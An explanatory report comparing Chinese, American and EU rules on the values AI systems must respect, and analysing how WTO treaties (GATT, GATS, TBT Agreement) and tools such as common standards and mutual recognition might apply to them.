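# Conflicting national value rules for AI and what trade law teaches about reconciling them

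## Value rules, interoperability and the trade terms needed to discuss them

Many governments now regulate what an AI system may say and do, and some of their requirements rest on moral or political values. China requires public chatbots to respect core socialist values, the European Union bases its AI law on fundamental rights, and the United States asks that the models its federal agencies buy be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. AI companies would mostly prefer to sell the same system everywhere. Where the values differ, a system that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another, or its maker may have to rework it for each market.

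Trade officials have long dealt with conflicting national rules for other products, such as food additives, car headlights and the wiring of household appliances. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization (WTO), which now has 166 members, has administered treaties that limit how far such differences may hold up imports. Governments have also developed common product standards and agreements to accept one another's rules or tests. Most of these tools were developed for hazards that engineers can measure. It is an open question how well they work for values, and whether countries that use them can keep their own values without a race to the bottom, in which each government loosens its rules for fear of losing business to countries with looser ones.

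### What counts as a value rule

A value rule is a public requirement that an AI system respect a moral, political or cultural value, rather than meet a purely physical or technical standard. "Public" means that a state imposes it, whether through a statute, a regulator's order or a condition for selling to the government. A company's own content policy is not a value rule, even if it is worded the same way. The Chinese requirement is a clear example because an official checking whether a chatbot complies has to read its answers and judge them against an idea of what socialist values require.

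A safety rule, by contrast, aims at measurable harm. If a country requires self-driving cars to stop before they hit a pedestrian, testers can drive a car at a dummy a hundred times and count the collisions, and testers from another country would get the same count.

An ethics declaration names values but imposes no duty. UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It is soft law, as da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) explains in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*. Such texts are voluntary and so abstract that lawyers struggle to turn them into obligations or to determine whether anyone complies. They influence national legislation, and a government that signs one commits itself publicly. But customs officers do not stop products for breaching a declaration, so it does not by itself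 create a trade barrier.

The line between value rules and safety rules is less sharp than these examples suggest, because every safety rule contains a value judgement about how much risk is tolerable. The preamble to the main WTO treaty on product rules, the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), leaves each country free to protect health or the environment "at the levels it considers appropriate". The two kinds of rule differ in what remains in dispute after a test. Two countries can set different limits for the surface temperature of an oven and still agree on how hot it is. If they have different ideas of blasphemy, however, they can read the same chatbot answer and disagree about whether anything went wrong.

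### Why AI turns values into a product matter

The buyer of an AI system pays for its behaviour, such as the answers it gives, the requests it refuses and the job applicants it ranks first. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a WTO Secretariat report first published in 2024, concludes that regulating AI requires regulating a product's "behaviour" and lists several reasons why this is hard. The behaviour emerges from training and is not written line by line, so an inspector cannot determine it just by reading the program code. The code is often a trade secret, and even programmers with full access may be unable to explain why a system reached a given decision. Behaviour also changes after the sale, through software updates, new data and the settings that millions of users choose.

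The same report distinguishes material risks, such as injuries or damage to property, from immaterial risks, such as those to privacy or other fundamental rights. Material risks are easy to quantify, and immaterial risks are harder. One product can carry both. A self-driving car's cameras can cause a crash if they fail, and they can also intrude on the privacy of passengers and passers-by. In these terms, a value rule is a rule against an immaterial risk. "Immaterial" here describes how hard the harm is to measure, not how much it matters.

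The WTO secretariat expects countries to have more trouble finding common ground on immaterial risks, because the relative importance of ethics, privacy or human rights varies from one economy to another. It regards such concerns as intrinsically prone to fragmentation, meaning differing national rules that raise costs for anyone who sells across borders. It also cites the policy researcher Hadrien Pouget, who doubts that rule-makers can cleanly separate value judgements from technical detail when both the technology and its harms are so complex.

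This is an expectation rather than a measured result, and one study in the report complicates it. The secretariat summarises a 2024 comparison by Fritz and colleagues of eleven AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, including China, the European Union and the United States. Governments pursued different priorities, but even where they shared a priority, they often chose different requirements to serve it. Where they chose the same requirement, they gave it a different scope or wording. The secretariat describes this fragmentation as unintended. If that is right, a good part of the divergence between AI rules has little to do with values, and governments could remove it without giving up anything they care about. The remaining differences are harder to resolve because they exist where countries want different things.

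### Technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment

Trade law has three basic terms for product rules that everyday English doesn't clearly distinguish. A toaster sold in the European Union illustrates all three.

A technical regulation is a mandatory document that sets the characteristics of a product or its related production methods. The binding rule for the toaster is the European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), which member states write into their national law. It covers most electrical equipment that runs on between 50 and 1,000 volts of alternating current. A company may sell a toaster only if the appliance does not endanger people, domestic animals or property when the owner installs, maintains and uses it properly. The directive sets out safety objectives and leaves the engineering detail to other documents.

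Much of that detail is in a standard, a document in which a recognised body sets product requirements and compliance is voluntary. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical goods. Its *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2019) runs to 87 pages and covers toasters, waffle irons, raclette grills and candy floss machines. The latest edition revised the tests of how a toaster behaves under abnormal conditions. National bodies then adopt the text. The British edition, BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2023), implements a European standard and derives from the IEC document.

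A voluntary standard can acquire much of the force of a law. If a toaster meets a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the authorities must presume that it meets the safety objectives the standard covers. A maker may ignore the standard and prove safety another way, but few have a reason to do the extra work. Whoever writes the standard therefore gains influence over what the law means in practice.

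Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a requirement. For a toaster, the European Union leaves this step to the manufacturer, without requiring outside approval, because it considers that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best. The manufacturer prepares technical documentation, carries out the assessment or has someone else do it, signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the toaster and keeps the documentation for ten years. Legislators often require a certificate from an independent laboratory for products they consider riskier.

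Each of the three terms applies less neatly to AI than to the toaster. A toaster stays essentially the same throughout its life, so a regulator can learn most of what it needs to know from one assessment before the sale. An AI system that passed a test in March may behave differently after an update in April. The WTO secretariat notes that a certificate issued before the sale may therefore not hold for the rest of the product's life, and it reports proposals for continuous checks. It also reports the view that AI needs "socio-technical" standards, which would combine engineering requirements with wider social considerations, though some experts doubt that anyone can write them.

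### What the GATT, the GATS and the TBT Agreement cover

Three WTO treaties matter most for product rules.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers trade in goods, including customs duties, import bans and the internal taxes and regulations that apply to imported products. It forbids members from favouring one member's goods over another's, or domestic goods over like imports, with exceptions for purposes such as protecting public morals.

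The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers trade in services, including those delivered across borders over the internet. Some of its duties apply to nearly all services, but only in the sectors a member has listed must it open its market to foreign suppliers and treat them at least as well as its own, subject to any conditions it has included in the list.

The TBT Agreement covers technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment for goods. It forbids members from treating imports less favourably than like domestic products, and from restricting trade more than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective. A legitimate objective is a public purpose that can justify a technical regulation, such as protecting health or preventing deception.

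The distinction between goods and services is hard to apply to AI. The WTO's handbook *The TBT Agreement* (2021) places the treaty among the agreements on goods, alongside the GATT. A toaster or a robot is clearly a good. A chatbot used through a web browser looks more like a service, and many products combine goods and services.

### Interoperability without uniformity

Engineers call two systems interoperable when they can work together, as when phones from different makers can call each other. In law, sets of rules are interoperable when a company can lawfully sell one product under several of them at a bearable cost.

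Policy writing often uses "interoperability" more loosely. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, for instance when several countries build the same standard into their laws. It treats harmonisation, the adoption of the same requirement by several countries, as effectively the same concept, since both make regulation simpler for companies to navigate. This definition is sensible for many purposes, but it is a poor fit for value rules because two countries that insist on different values would fall short of interoperability by definition, however easily products pass between them.

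Rules do not have to be uniform for a product to trade easily, as the toaster shows. The European Union's directive does not cover household plugs and sockets, and German plugs do not fit Irish sockets. A manufacturer sells the same toaster in both markets and fits a different plug for each. The difference costs a few cents, and nobody regards it as a serious barrier.

Whether one chatbot can comply with different countries' value rules depends on how the rules differ. If one country requires a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine and another requires it to cite its sources, a single chatbot can do both everywhere. But some rules contradict each other. If two neighbours each require a chatbot to describe a disputed province as their own, no single answer is lawful in both, so the maker has to provide a different answer in each country. The two countries could agree on a uniform rule only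 if one government gave way.

The cost of complying with different national rules also falls unevenly, because a large developer can more easily employ lawyers and testers for every market. Humera Malik, the chief executive of the industrial AI company Canvass AI, told a WTO workshop that divergent AI rules strain resources and are difficult to navigate without specialised knowledge. Malik proposed more convergence. By contrast, Liu and Lin, writing in the *Harvard International Law Journal* in 2020, accept that human rights offer a promising baseline for many but argue that the trading system should defer more to local values and cultural contexts on AI. Both positions are compatible with interoperability in the narrower sense, but they differ over how much governments should adjust and how much companies should.

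### Four families of tools

Trade practice offers four ways to let a product move between countries with different rules. The TBT Agreement covers all four, but its provisions on each differ greatly in force.

- Common standards: countries base their requirements on the same text, as with the IEC's document on toasters. WTO members must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the objective they pursue.
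- Acceptance of foreign rules: the importing country admits a product made under a different foreign rule. Two countries can promise this to each other, which is mutual recognition of rules, or one can find on its own that a foreign rule achieves its level of protection, which is equivalence. The treaty asks members only for "positive consideration".
- Acceptance of foreign tests: each country keeps its own rules but relies on tests or certificates made abroad against them, often through an agreement on mutual recognition of tests. Members must accept foreign results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance.
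- National versions: the maker adjusts one product to the rules of each market, and no government changes anything. Except in urgent cases, the treaty requires a reasonable interval between the publication of a new rule and its entry into force, so that foreign producers have time to adapt.

The tools differ in who has to adapt. Under common standards, governments must agree on content before anything is sold. With national versions, governments keep their own rules and the producer pays to comply with each. When values are at stake, accepting a foreign rule requires the biggest concession from an importing country, because its citizens will then use products that follow another country's values. Accepting a foreign test requires a much smaller concession, because the importing country has to trust the laboratory but not the values of the laboratory's home country.

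Governments and companies routinely combine these approaches. The maker of a toaster sold in Ireland, for example, follows a common standard, assesses the toaster's compliance itself and fits a plug for the Irish market.

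## How national AI value rules differ

Chinese, American and European officials all want AI that is accurate and harmless, so it is hard to tell from their official aims how far their national value rules conflict. But the rules apply to different things. China has developers test the answers a chatbot gives, the United States sets terms for what its own agencies buy, and the European Union mostly regulates what people use AI for.

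### China: testing what a chatbot answers

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) govern chatbots and other services that generate content for the public in China. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners summarises providers' central duty as keeping that content in line with socialist core values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Providers must also respect other people's health, reputation and privacy, and take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital rules, translates the government's aims in the first article as promoting the healthy development of generative AI, safeguarding national security and the public interest, and protecting the rights of citizens and organisations.

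The measures are too general to test a model against. The detail is in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism, and spreading false and harmful information. Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender or age. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern individual rights, such as privacy. The remaining two, grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical advice. Much of this list would be familiar to a European or American regulator, and the most distinctive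 items are the political ones in the core-values group.

To assess a model, the developer builds three banks of questions and updates each at least once a month:

- At least 2,000 questions cover all 31 risks. Human testers put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and the developer checks at least 1,000 by automated means. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk.
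- At least 500 questions are ones the model should refuse, because they invite a violation of core values or discrimination. In a sample of at least 300, the model must refuse at least 95%.
- At least 500 questions are ones the model should answer. They cover subjects such as China's political system, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", the people whom the state honours for dying for the country. In a sample of at least 300, the model may refuse at most 5%.

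In the smallest permitted samples, a model must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions and may refuse at most 15 of 300 legitimate ones. The cap on refusals prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that won't discuss China at all. Developers of specialised models may leave subjects outside the model's field out of the questions it should answer, but they must then add those subjects to the questions it should refuse. The 90% requirement applies to the model's output before any filter removes or changes part of it.

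The standard is formally a recommendation but, like the European standard for toasters, it gains force from a legal procedure. Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the local cyberspace authority, and the standard's introduction lists support for this filing among its purposes. *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, describes the procedure under the May 2024 draft. Developers ran the tests themselves or hired an agency, and submitted their test questions, blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. The authorities then tested the model too, so a developer needed more than good results in its own tests.

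It is less clear how strictly officials apply the numbers. According to the Chinese technology company NetEase, cited in Bit Wise, provincial authorities often demand more than the standard does. NetEase advised developers to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. But NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to recommend extra work. In a note to its English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, the American research centre CSET doubts that officials can enforce the more stringent measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. The filing system is nonetheless in heavy use. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services completed national filing between April 2024 and the end of 2025.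 Another 48 followed in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

### The United States: conditions for selling to the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that developers have built according to two principles:

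- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully. They must prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

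The order's stated reason is that Americans of all ages will learn and get information from AI, and that ideological agendas make its answers less accurate. In one of the order's examples, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. In another, a model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request about other groups.

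Agencies received their instructions on 11 December 2025 from Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend and buy. His memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It requires every agency that seeks bids for a language model to ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data (a "card"), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

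An agency may ask for more information if its planned use requires it. It can request the vendor's system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question), the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. It can also ask which training took place outside the United States, and whether the vendor modified the model to comply with another government's regulation. Vought does not prescribe a particular test or passing score. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and under the executive order the vendor then pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

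These rules apply only to federal purchases, so a company that sells nothing to federal agencies can ignore both principles. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Models that an agency acquires under a free open-source licence are also exempt, but agencies should still check them before use. The memorandum expires after two years unless the director extends it. The order expresses reluctance to regulate how privately sold models work, but the government may be taking an interest in private sales. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, invited comments on a draft policy statement about the manipulation of AI outputs.

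### The European Union: banned practices and high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's copy of the act with this year's changes marked, opens with the act's purposes, which are to improve the internal market and promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including democracy and the rule of law.

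The act's strictest provisions are bans. In the EU, nobody may sell or use AI that manipulates people into decisions likely to cause significant harm, or that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty with the same effect. The act also forbids social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and software that infers people's race, political opinions or religion from biometric data such as their faces. Schools and employers may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the act, describe the prohibited practices as harmful and abusive and as contradicting certain Union values.

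The amendment added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These bans do concern output, but the EU sets no percentage. A provider violates them if its system is intended for such material, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. A European provider therefore has to judge what is reasonable and may have to defend that judgement, while a Chinese developer can compare its refusal rate with 95%.

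The act permits high-risk AI systems but imposes duties on their makers, called providers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the main list of high-risk uses, which includes selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness, deciding who enters a school and evaluating what students have learnt. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) outlines the providers' duties: they must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, carry out a conformity assessment before the sale and monitor the system afterwards. Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. Most of these duties concern how a company designs and supervises the system, and the act does not list opinions that a chatbot may or may not express.

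The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties. Cooley, another law firm, sets the old and new dates side by side:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Telling users that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Bans on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | none | 2 December 2026 |
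| High-risk uses such as education and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union says it delayed these duties mainly because the technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late. It maintains that the changes do not lower the level of protection. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the new ones apply from 2 December 2026, but the main duties for AI in schools and hiring begin only in December 2027.

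All three governments regard their rules as protecting the public, and all three sets of rules require someone to make a judgement that others could dispute. A Chinese tester has to decide what harms the national image, an American contracting officer has to decide what counts as an ideological dogma, and a European regulator has to decide when a social score leads to unjustified treatment.

Other new AI laws depend less on judgements of this kind. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and to disclose that a service uses AI. It also requires risk management and human oversight for systems that affect safety. These duties serve honesty and safety, and companies could meet similar duties elsewhere with much the same measures. But Völkerrechtsblog notes that much of the law depends on secondary rules and guidelines, so its requirements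 could still differ in practice from those of other countries.

### How often governments choose the same requirement

Fritz and colleagues compared eleven rulebooks from seven jurisdictions and found that they differ in priorities, requirements and scope. The study, published in May 2024, related each rulebook to the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies (Digital Policy Alert, 2024). It counted 74 different requirements and 744 uses of them, an average of about ten uses per requirement. Much of this repetition must be within countries, because the study found that governments rarely use the same requirement across borders and singled out only three exceptions.

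One of the study's examples is the OECD principle of respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, the principle closest to the value rules discussed here. Governments that had endorsed similar wording implemented it differently in several respects.

National rules may differ partly because governments build them from older bodies of law. *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) identifies ten policy areas that governments draw on. The three sets of rules above fit this pattern: China's resemble its controls on online content, the American ones are procurement rules, and the EU's build on product safety law. The rules also differ in what they regulate. According to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, China and the United States focus on particular technologies such as generative AI, whereas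 the EU, Canada and Brazil also regulate applications such as healthcare.

The 2024 count predates the American order and the final Chinese standard, so it is better evidence of a pattern than of the current number of differences. It also doesn't measure how serious each difference is. One product may be able to satisfy two countries' rules despite twenty differences, but a single pair of incompatible requirements would make that impossible. Fritz and Giardini warn that companies may abandon whole markets rather than work through the details of each country's rules. Whether companies have to leave depends mostly on whether the requirements are compatible.

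### Added duties, different thresholds and contradictory commands

A company that wants to sell one product in two countries needs to know whether any product is lawful in both. This test sorts differences between rules into three kinds.

- Added duties: one country requires something about which the other has no rule. The company can do what both ask, at some extra cost.
- Different thresholds: both countries require the same thing, but one requires more of it. Any product that meets the stricter rule also meets the looser one.
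- Contradictory commands: one country requires what the other forbids, so no single output satisfies both.

A ban usually works like an added duty. The EU bans schools from using AI that infers students' emotions, for example, and a company can leave that feature out everywhere. The ban would contradict another country's rule only if that country required the feature.

When two countries set different thresholds, meeting the stricter one satisfies both only if exceeding a threshold never breaks another rule. China, for example, expects a model to refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of legitimate ones. A developer could stay safely above the first limit by making its model refuse anything doubtful, but it would then risk exceeding the second. Within one country the two limits are compatible, because the same authority decides which questions are legitimate. If two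 countries had limits like these but disagreed about which questions were legitimate, some questions would be subject to contradictory commands, even though both rules consisted of percentages.

### One study-help chatbot in three markets

Suppose a company has a chatbot that explains homework and quizzes students. It wants to offer the chatbot to the public in China, to schools in the European Union and to an American federal agency for staff training.

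The company's duties in Europe depend on how schools use the chatbot. The European Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that reports on each student's progress. If teachers use the reports to decide grades, the assistant is high-risk. A language app that students choose to use and that doesn't lead to a certificate is not high-risk. The exact boundaries were still unsettled in May 2026, when the Commission opened a consultation on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If the chatbot's output affects grades and the company launches it after 2 December 2027, it will need logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment.

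China and the United States have added duties of their own. The Chinese standard requires a service suitable for minors to let guardians set limits, such as how long a child can use it. The American agency must ask for a channel through which staff can report biased answers. The company can build these features into one product without making it worse for users in other countries.

Governments could set different thresholds for discrimination even where they agree that it is wrong. A chatbot that told girls not to bother with engineering would violate the values of all three governments. China requires that at least 90% of sampled answers contain none of 31 risks, including gender discrimination. The American memorandum sets no pass mark, but suppose the agency's contract required 97% on a test of discriminatory answers. A model that scored 98% on both tests would meet both requirements,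 so the company could aim for the higher threshold everywhere.

This works only if the testers agree on what discrimination is. They probably would in the clear case of the girls and engineering. But the American order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that developers should not build into models. A tester who accepts those concepts and one who rejects them may mark the same answer differently, for example when a model explains why two groups have unequal exam results. Two scores of 98% would then measure different things, and raising one may lower the other.

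Most history questions cause no conflict. If a student asks when the Qing dynasty fell, the American principles call for a correct answer, and so in effect does the Chinese standard, which counts history among the subjects a general chatbot should not refuse. A conflict is more likely if the student asks how many people the army killed in Beijing in June 1989. The standard mentions no specific events, and developers write their own question banks, but a developer would have good reason to treat this question as forbidden because officials could see an answer as harming the national image or undermining social stability. Bit Wise uses the Tiananmen Square protests in an invented example of a model that declines to answer.

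Under the American truth-seeking principle, a compliant model would instead explain that soldiers killed protesters and bystanders, that estimates of the number vary widely, and that the true figure is uncertain. A polite refusal contains no false statement, but it would be a weak defence under the American order, which includes a selective refusal, the one over images of white people's achievements, among its examples of ideological bias. Disclosure would not obviously help either, because the neutrality principle permits built-in judgements that the user can readily see, but the truth-seeking principle has no such exception. On this question, the two governments' commands are contradictory, or very nearly so.

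The bans in the EU's AI Act don't require a study chatbot to answer a question about 1989, so a refusal alone would probably be lawful in a European school. But if the chatbot marked down essays that mentioned the killings, the school would be using a biased high-risk system, and the Act's rules on data quality and human oversight would become relevant.

The company could reduce the problem by selling only a mathematics tutor. The Chinese standard would then let it leave history questions out of those the chatbot should answer, as long as the chatbot refused them. An American agency that wanted help with algebra might not mind, since under the memorandum the importance of each principle depends on the use. But this would not help a company whose customers want a history tutor.

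The company also faces a contradiction only if it insists on one version for both markets. The Chinese rules apply to what it offers the public in China, and the American rules apply to the model the agency buys. The company could offer versions that answer differently in each market, but if both came from the same model, the agency could ask which changes the company had made to comply with Chinese regulation.

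## Which trade rules reach an AI value rule

A government can challenge another country's AI rule at the WTO only under a treaty that covers the rule. The choice of treaty matters because the GATS has only a weaker version of the TBT Agreement's ban on needlessly restrictive rules, and that version applies only where a country has promised to open the sector concerned. Which treaty applies depends on whether the AI is a good or a service, whether the rule is a technical regulation, whether companies have to comply with it, and whether the government is only buying AI for its own use.

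### Goods and services

The TBT Agreement, an annex to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, is usually read as covering goods, not services. Its first article covers "all products, including industrial and agricultural products", which does not obviously exclude services, but its preamble presents the treaty as a way to further the aims of the GATT, which concerns goods. *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* (Ko, 2026) takes "products" to mean goods for this reason in examining how the EU's AI Act fits the TBT Agreement.

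AI inside a physical product is easy to classify. In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine treats the AI in a self-driving vehicle or a receptionist robot as part of the good, and AI that supplies information by itself as a service. A chatbot that people use over the internet is therefore probably a service. Car navigation is harder to classify because a driver can buy a dedicated device or download an app that does the same thing, and Sekine finds no settled answer for it.

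A talking doll poses a similar problem. If the language model runs on a chip inside the doll, the whole toy is a good. If the doll sends the child's questions to a server abroad and plays back the answers, the doll is still a good, but the conversation looks more like a service. A rule about what the doll may tell children would affect both.

WTO law allows for such mixtures. *Canada – Periodicals* (1997) concerned a Canadian tax on certain magazines. A magazine is a good, but the advertising space in it is a service, and the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the GATT and the GATS can both apply to one measure. Ko infers that the TBT Agreement might cover only the physical part of an AI product. The agreement's duty to announce draft rules would then not apply to the service part, and other countries might learn too little about a new rule to judge its effect on trade.

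According to Sekine, the EU agrees with countries that would apply the GATS to digital services even when a company could deliver them in a physical product. But the EU's AI Act treats AI systems mainly as products. A WTO panel would not have to follow either classification.

If a chatbot is a service, most duties depend on the importing country's schedule, the list of sectors it has promised to open. In those sectors, a country may not limit the number of suppliers unless its schedule allows it to. In 2005 the Appellate Body treated an American ban on online gambling as a quota of zero. On similar reasoning, the EU's ban on inferring students' emotions could breach a promise to open the market for online tutoring, if the EU has made one.

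Many of the schedules date from the 1990s, so it can be hard to tell what a country has promised. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Soprana, 2022), a doctoral thesis on AI and trade law, warns that AI services are difficult to classify. The study-help chatbot could be an education service or a computer service, and a country may have opened one sector but not the other.

Even in an open sector, the GATS restricts technical standards only loosely. A country breaks the rule if its standard undermines its promise, fails a test such as being no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service, and was not reasonably foreseeable at the time of the promise. Soprana asks whether negotiators in the 1990s and early 2000s could have foreseen AI standards. If they could not, a complaint becomes easier. But China could answer that it already censored the internet when it joined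 the WTO in 2001, so other members had reason to expect limits on what a chatbot may say about politics.

The GATS also lacks the TBT Agreement's duty to base rules on international standards. It only requires taking account of the international standards a country already applies. Soprana concludes that governments have more freedom to write their own AI standards for services than for goods. A government could therefore face a stricter test for its value rule on a talking doll than for the same rule on a chatbot.

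### Product characteristics

For goods, the TBT Agreement's strictest duties apply only if the value rule is a technical regulation. The Appellate Body developed three criteria in *EC – Asbestos* (2001), about a French ban on asbestos, and *EC – Sardines* (2002), about which fish companies could sell as sardines in Europe:

- The rule applies to an identifiable product or group of products.
- It lays down one or more characteristics of the product.
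- Compliance is mandatory.

A rule can lay down a product characteristic by forbidding it, as France did when it required products to contain no asbestos fibres. A ban on toys that manipulate children could also lay down a product characteristic.

It is less clear that a value can be a product characteristic. In *EC – Asbestos*, the Appellate Body described characteristics as "objectively definable" features or qualities, and its examples included size, colour and flammability. A model's refusal rate on a fixed list of questions seems to fit that description, but harm to the national image seems not to, because the result depends on who does the testing. A complainant could point to the percentages in the Chinese standard, and China could reply that those percentages are tallies of political judgements. If a panel accepted that reply, vague value rules would be more likely than precise ones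 to escape the TBT Agreement, which would give governments an odd incentive to write vague rules.

Most of the published analysis concerns the EU's AI Act. Soprana's *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the act's bans could conflict with both treaties. Soprana considers the act a technical regulation because it applies to products that use AI, sets their characteristics according to risk, and is binding. Ko also considers it a technical regulation, citing its requirements for risk management, data quality and technical documentation.

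Da Fonseca Azevedo (2025), in *From transparency to standards*, is less certain that the act's risk classes are connected closely enough to product characteristics. The doubt is reasonable because the EU's ban on emotion-reading software depends on who uses it and why. The same software may be illegal when a school uses it to watch students and lawful when a hospital uses it for treatment.

The Appellate Body considered a comparable rule in *EC – Seal Products* (2014). The EU had banned seal products but made exceptions, including one for products from Inuit hunts. The Appellate Body held that this regime did not lay down product characteristics, because the exceptions depended on who had hunted the seal and for what purpose. Some of the AI Act's bans are closer to the seal regime than to the French ban on asbestos. The act's requirements for accuracy and automatic logging are more like ordinary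 product characteristics.

A rule that is not a technical regulation can still be challenged under the GATT if it affects the sale of goods, as the EU's seal regime was. But the complainant can't rely on the TBT Agreement's duties for technical regulations, such as the duty to use international standards.

Governments can also invoke exceptions, so a rule that conflicts with a treaty does not necessarily breach it. Fang finds in *欧盟《人工智能法案》在GATS规则下的合法性* that the AI Act's bans may conflict with parts of the GATS but that the EU could escape liability in specific circumstances. Sekine thinks the EU could defend the act on grounds such as public morals, safety or privacy, but would find it hardest to show that the act is necessary for those purposes.

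### Training as a production method

The definition of a technical regulation includes rules on "related processes and production methods". Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, reprint the WTO's explanation that the way a company makes a product can affect the product's characteristics, and a government may then prefer to regulate the method. For an AI model, training is a large part of the production method.

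In *EC – Seal Products*, the Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between a production method and the product's characteristics, but it did not decide whether the rules on hunting met this requirement. *What is a Technical Regulation in the TBT Agreement* therefore treats the coverage of production methods as unsettled.

Training probably has a stronger connection to the final product than hunting does. A model trained on different data gives different answers, whereas a sealskin is much the same whoever killed the seal. The AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, partly so that the finished system does not discriminate. A panel could easily regard that as a rule about a related production method. A rule requiring companies to pay their data labellers a minimum wage would have almost no connection with the model's answers.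 The act's requirement for a quality management system falls in between.

The more recent panel ruling in *EU – Palm Oil (Malaysia)* (2024) points towards a broader reading. The panel treated the EU's conditions for counting a biofuel as renewable as rules on product characteristics. Da Fonseca Azevedo suggests that the same reasoning could bring the AI Act under the TBT Agreement. If "renewable" is a characteristic of a fuel, "high-risk" might be a characteristic of an AI system. But later panels do not have to follow this ruling, and its reasoning fits poorly with the Appellate Body's approach in the seals case.

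### What follows for conformity assessment

If the AI Act is a technical regulation, the TBT Agreement also covers assessments of whether a product complies with the Act. These assessments must not be stricter than necessary to give the importing country adequate confidence that the product complies. Panels and the Appellate Body have accepted that such confidence may require stricter checks where non-compliance would be more dangerous.

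Ko argues that this test suits AI badly, because a system may keep changing after its assessment. The EU might ask for more than it needs if it demanded a new assessment after every minor update, but the original assessment would soon lose its value if the EU rarely asked for another. The act addresses this by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes that the provider planned and the first assessment covered. Ko doubts that providers can predict how a system that continues to learn will behave.

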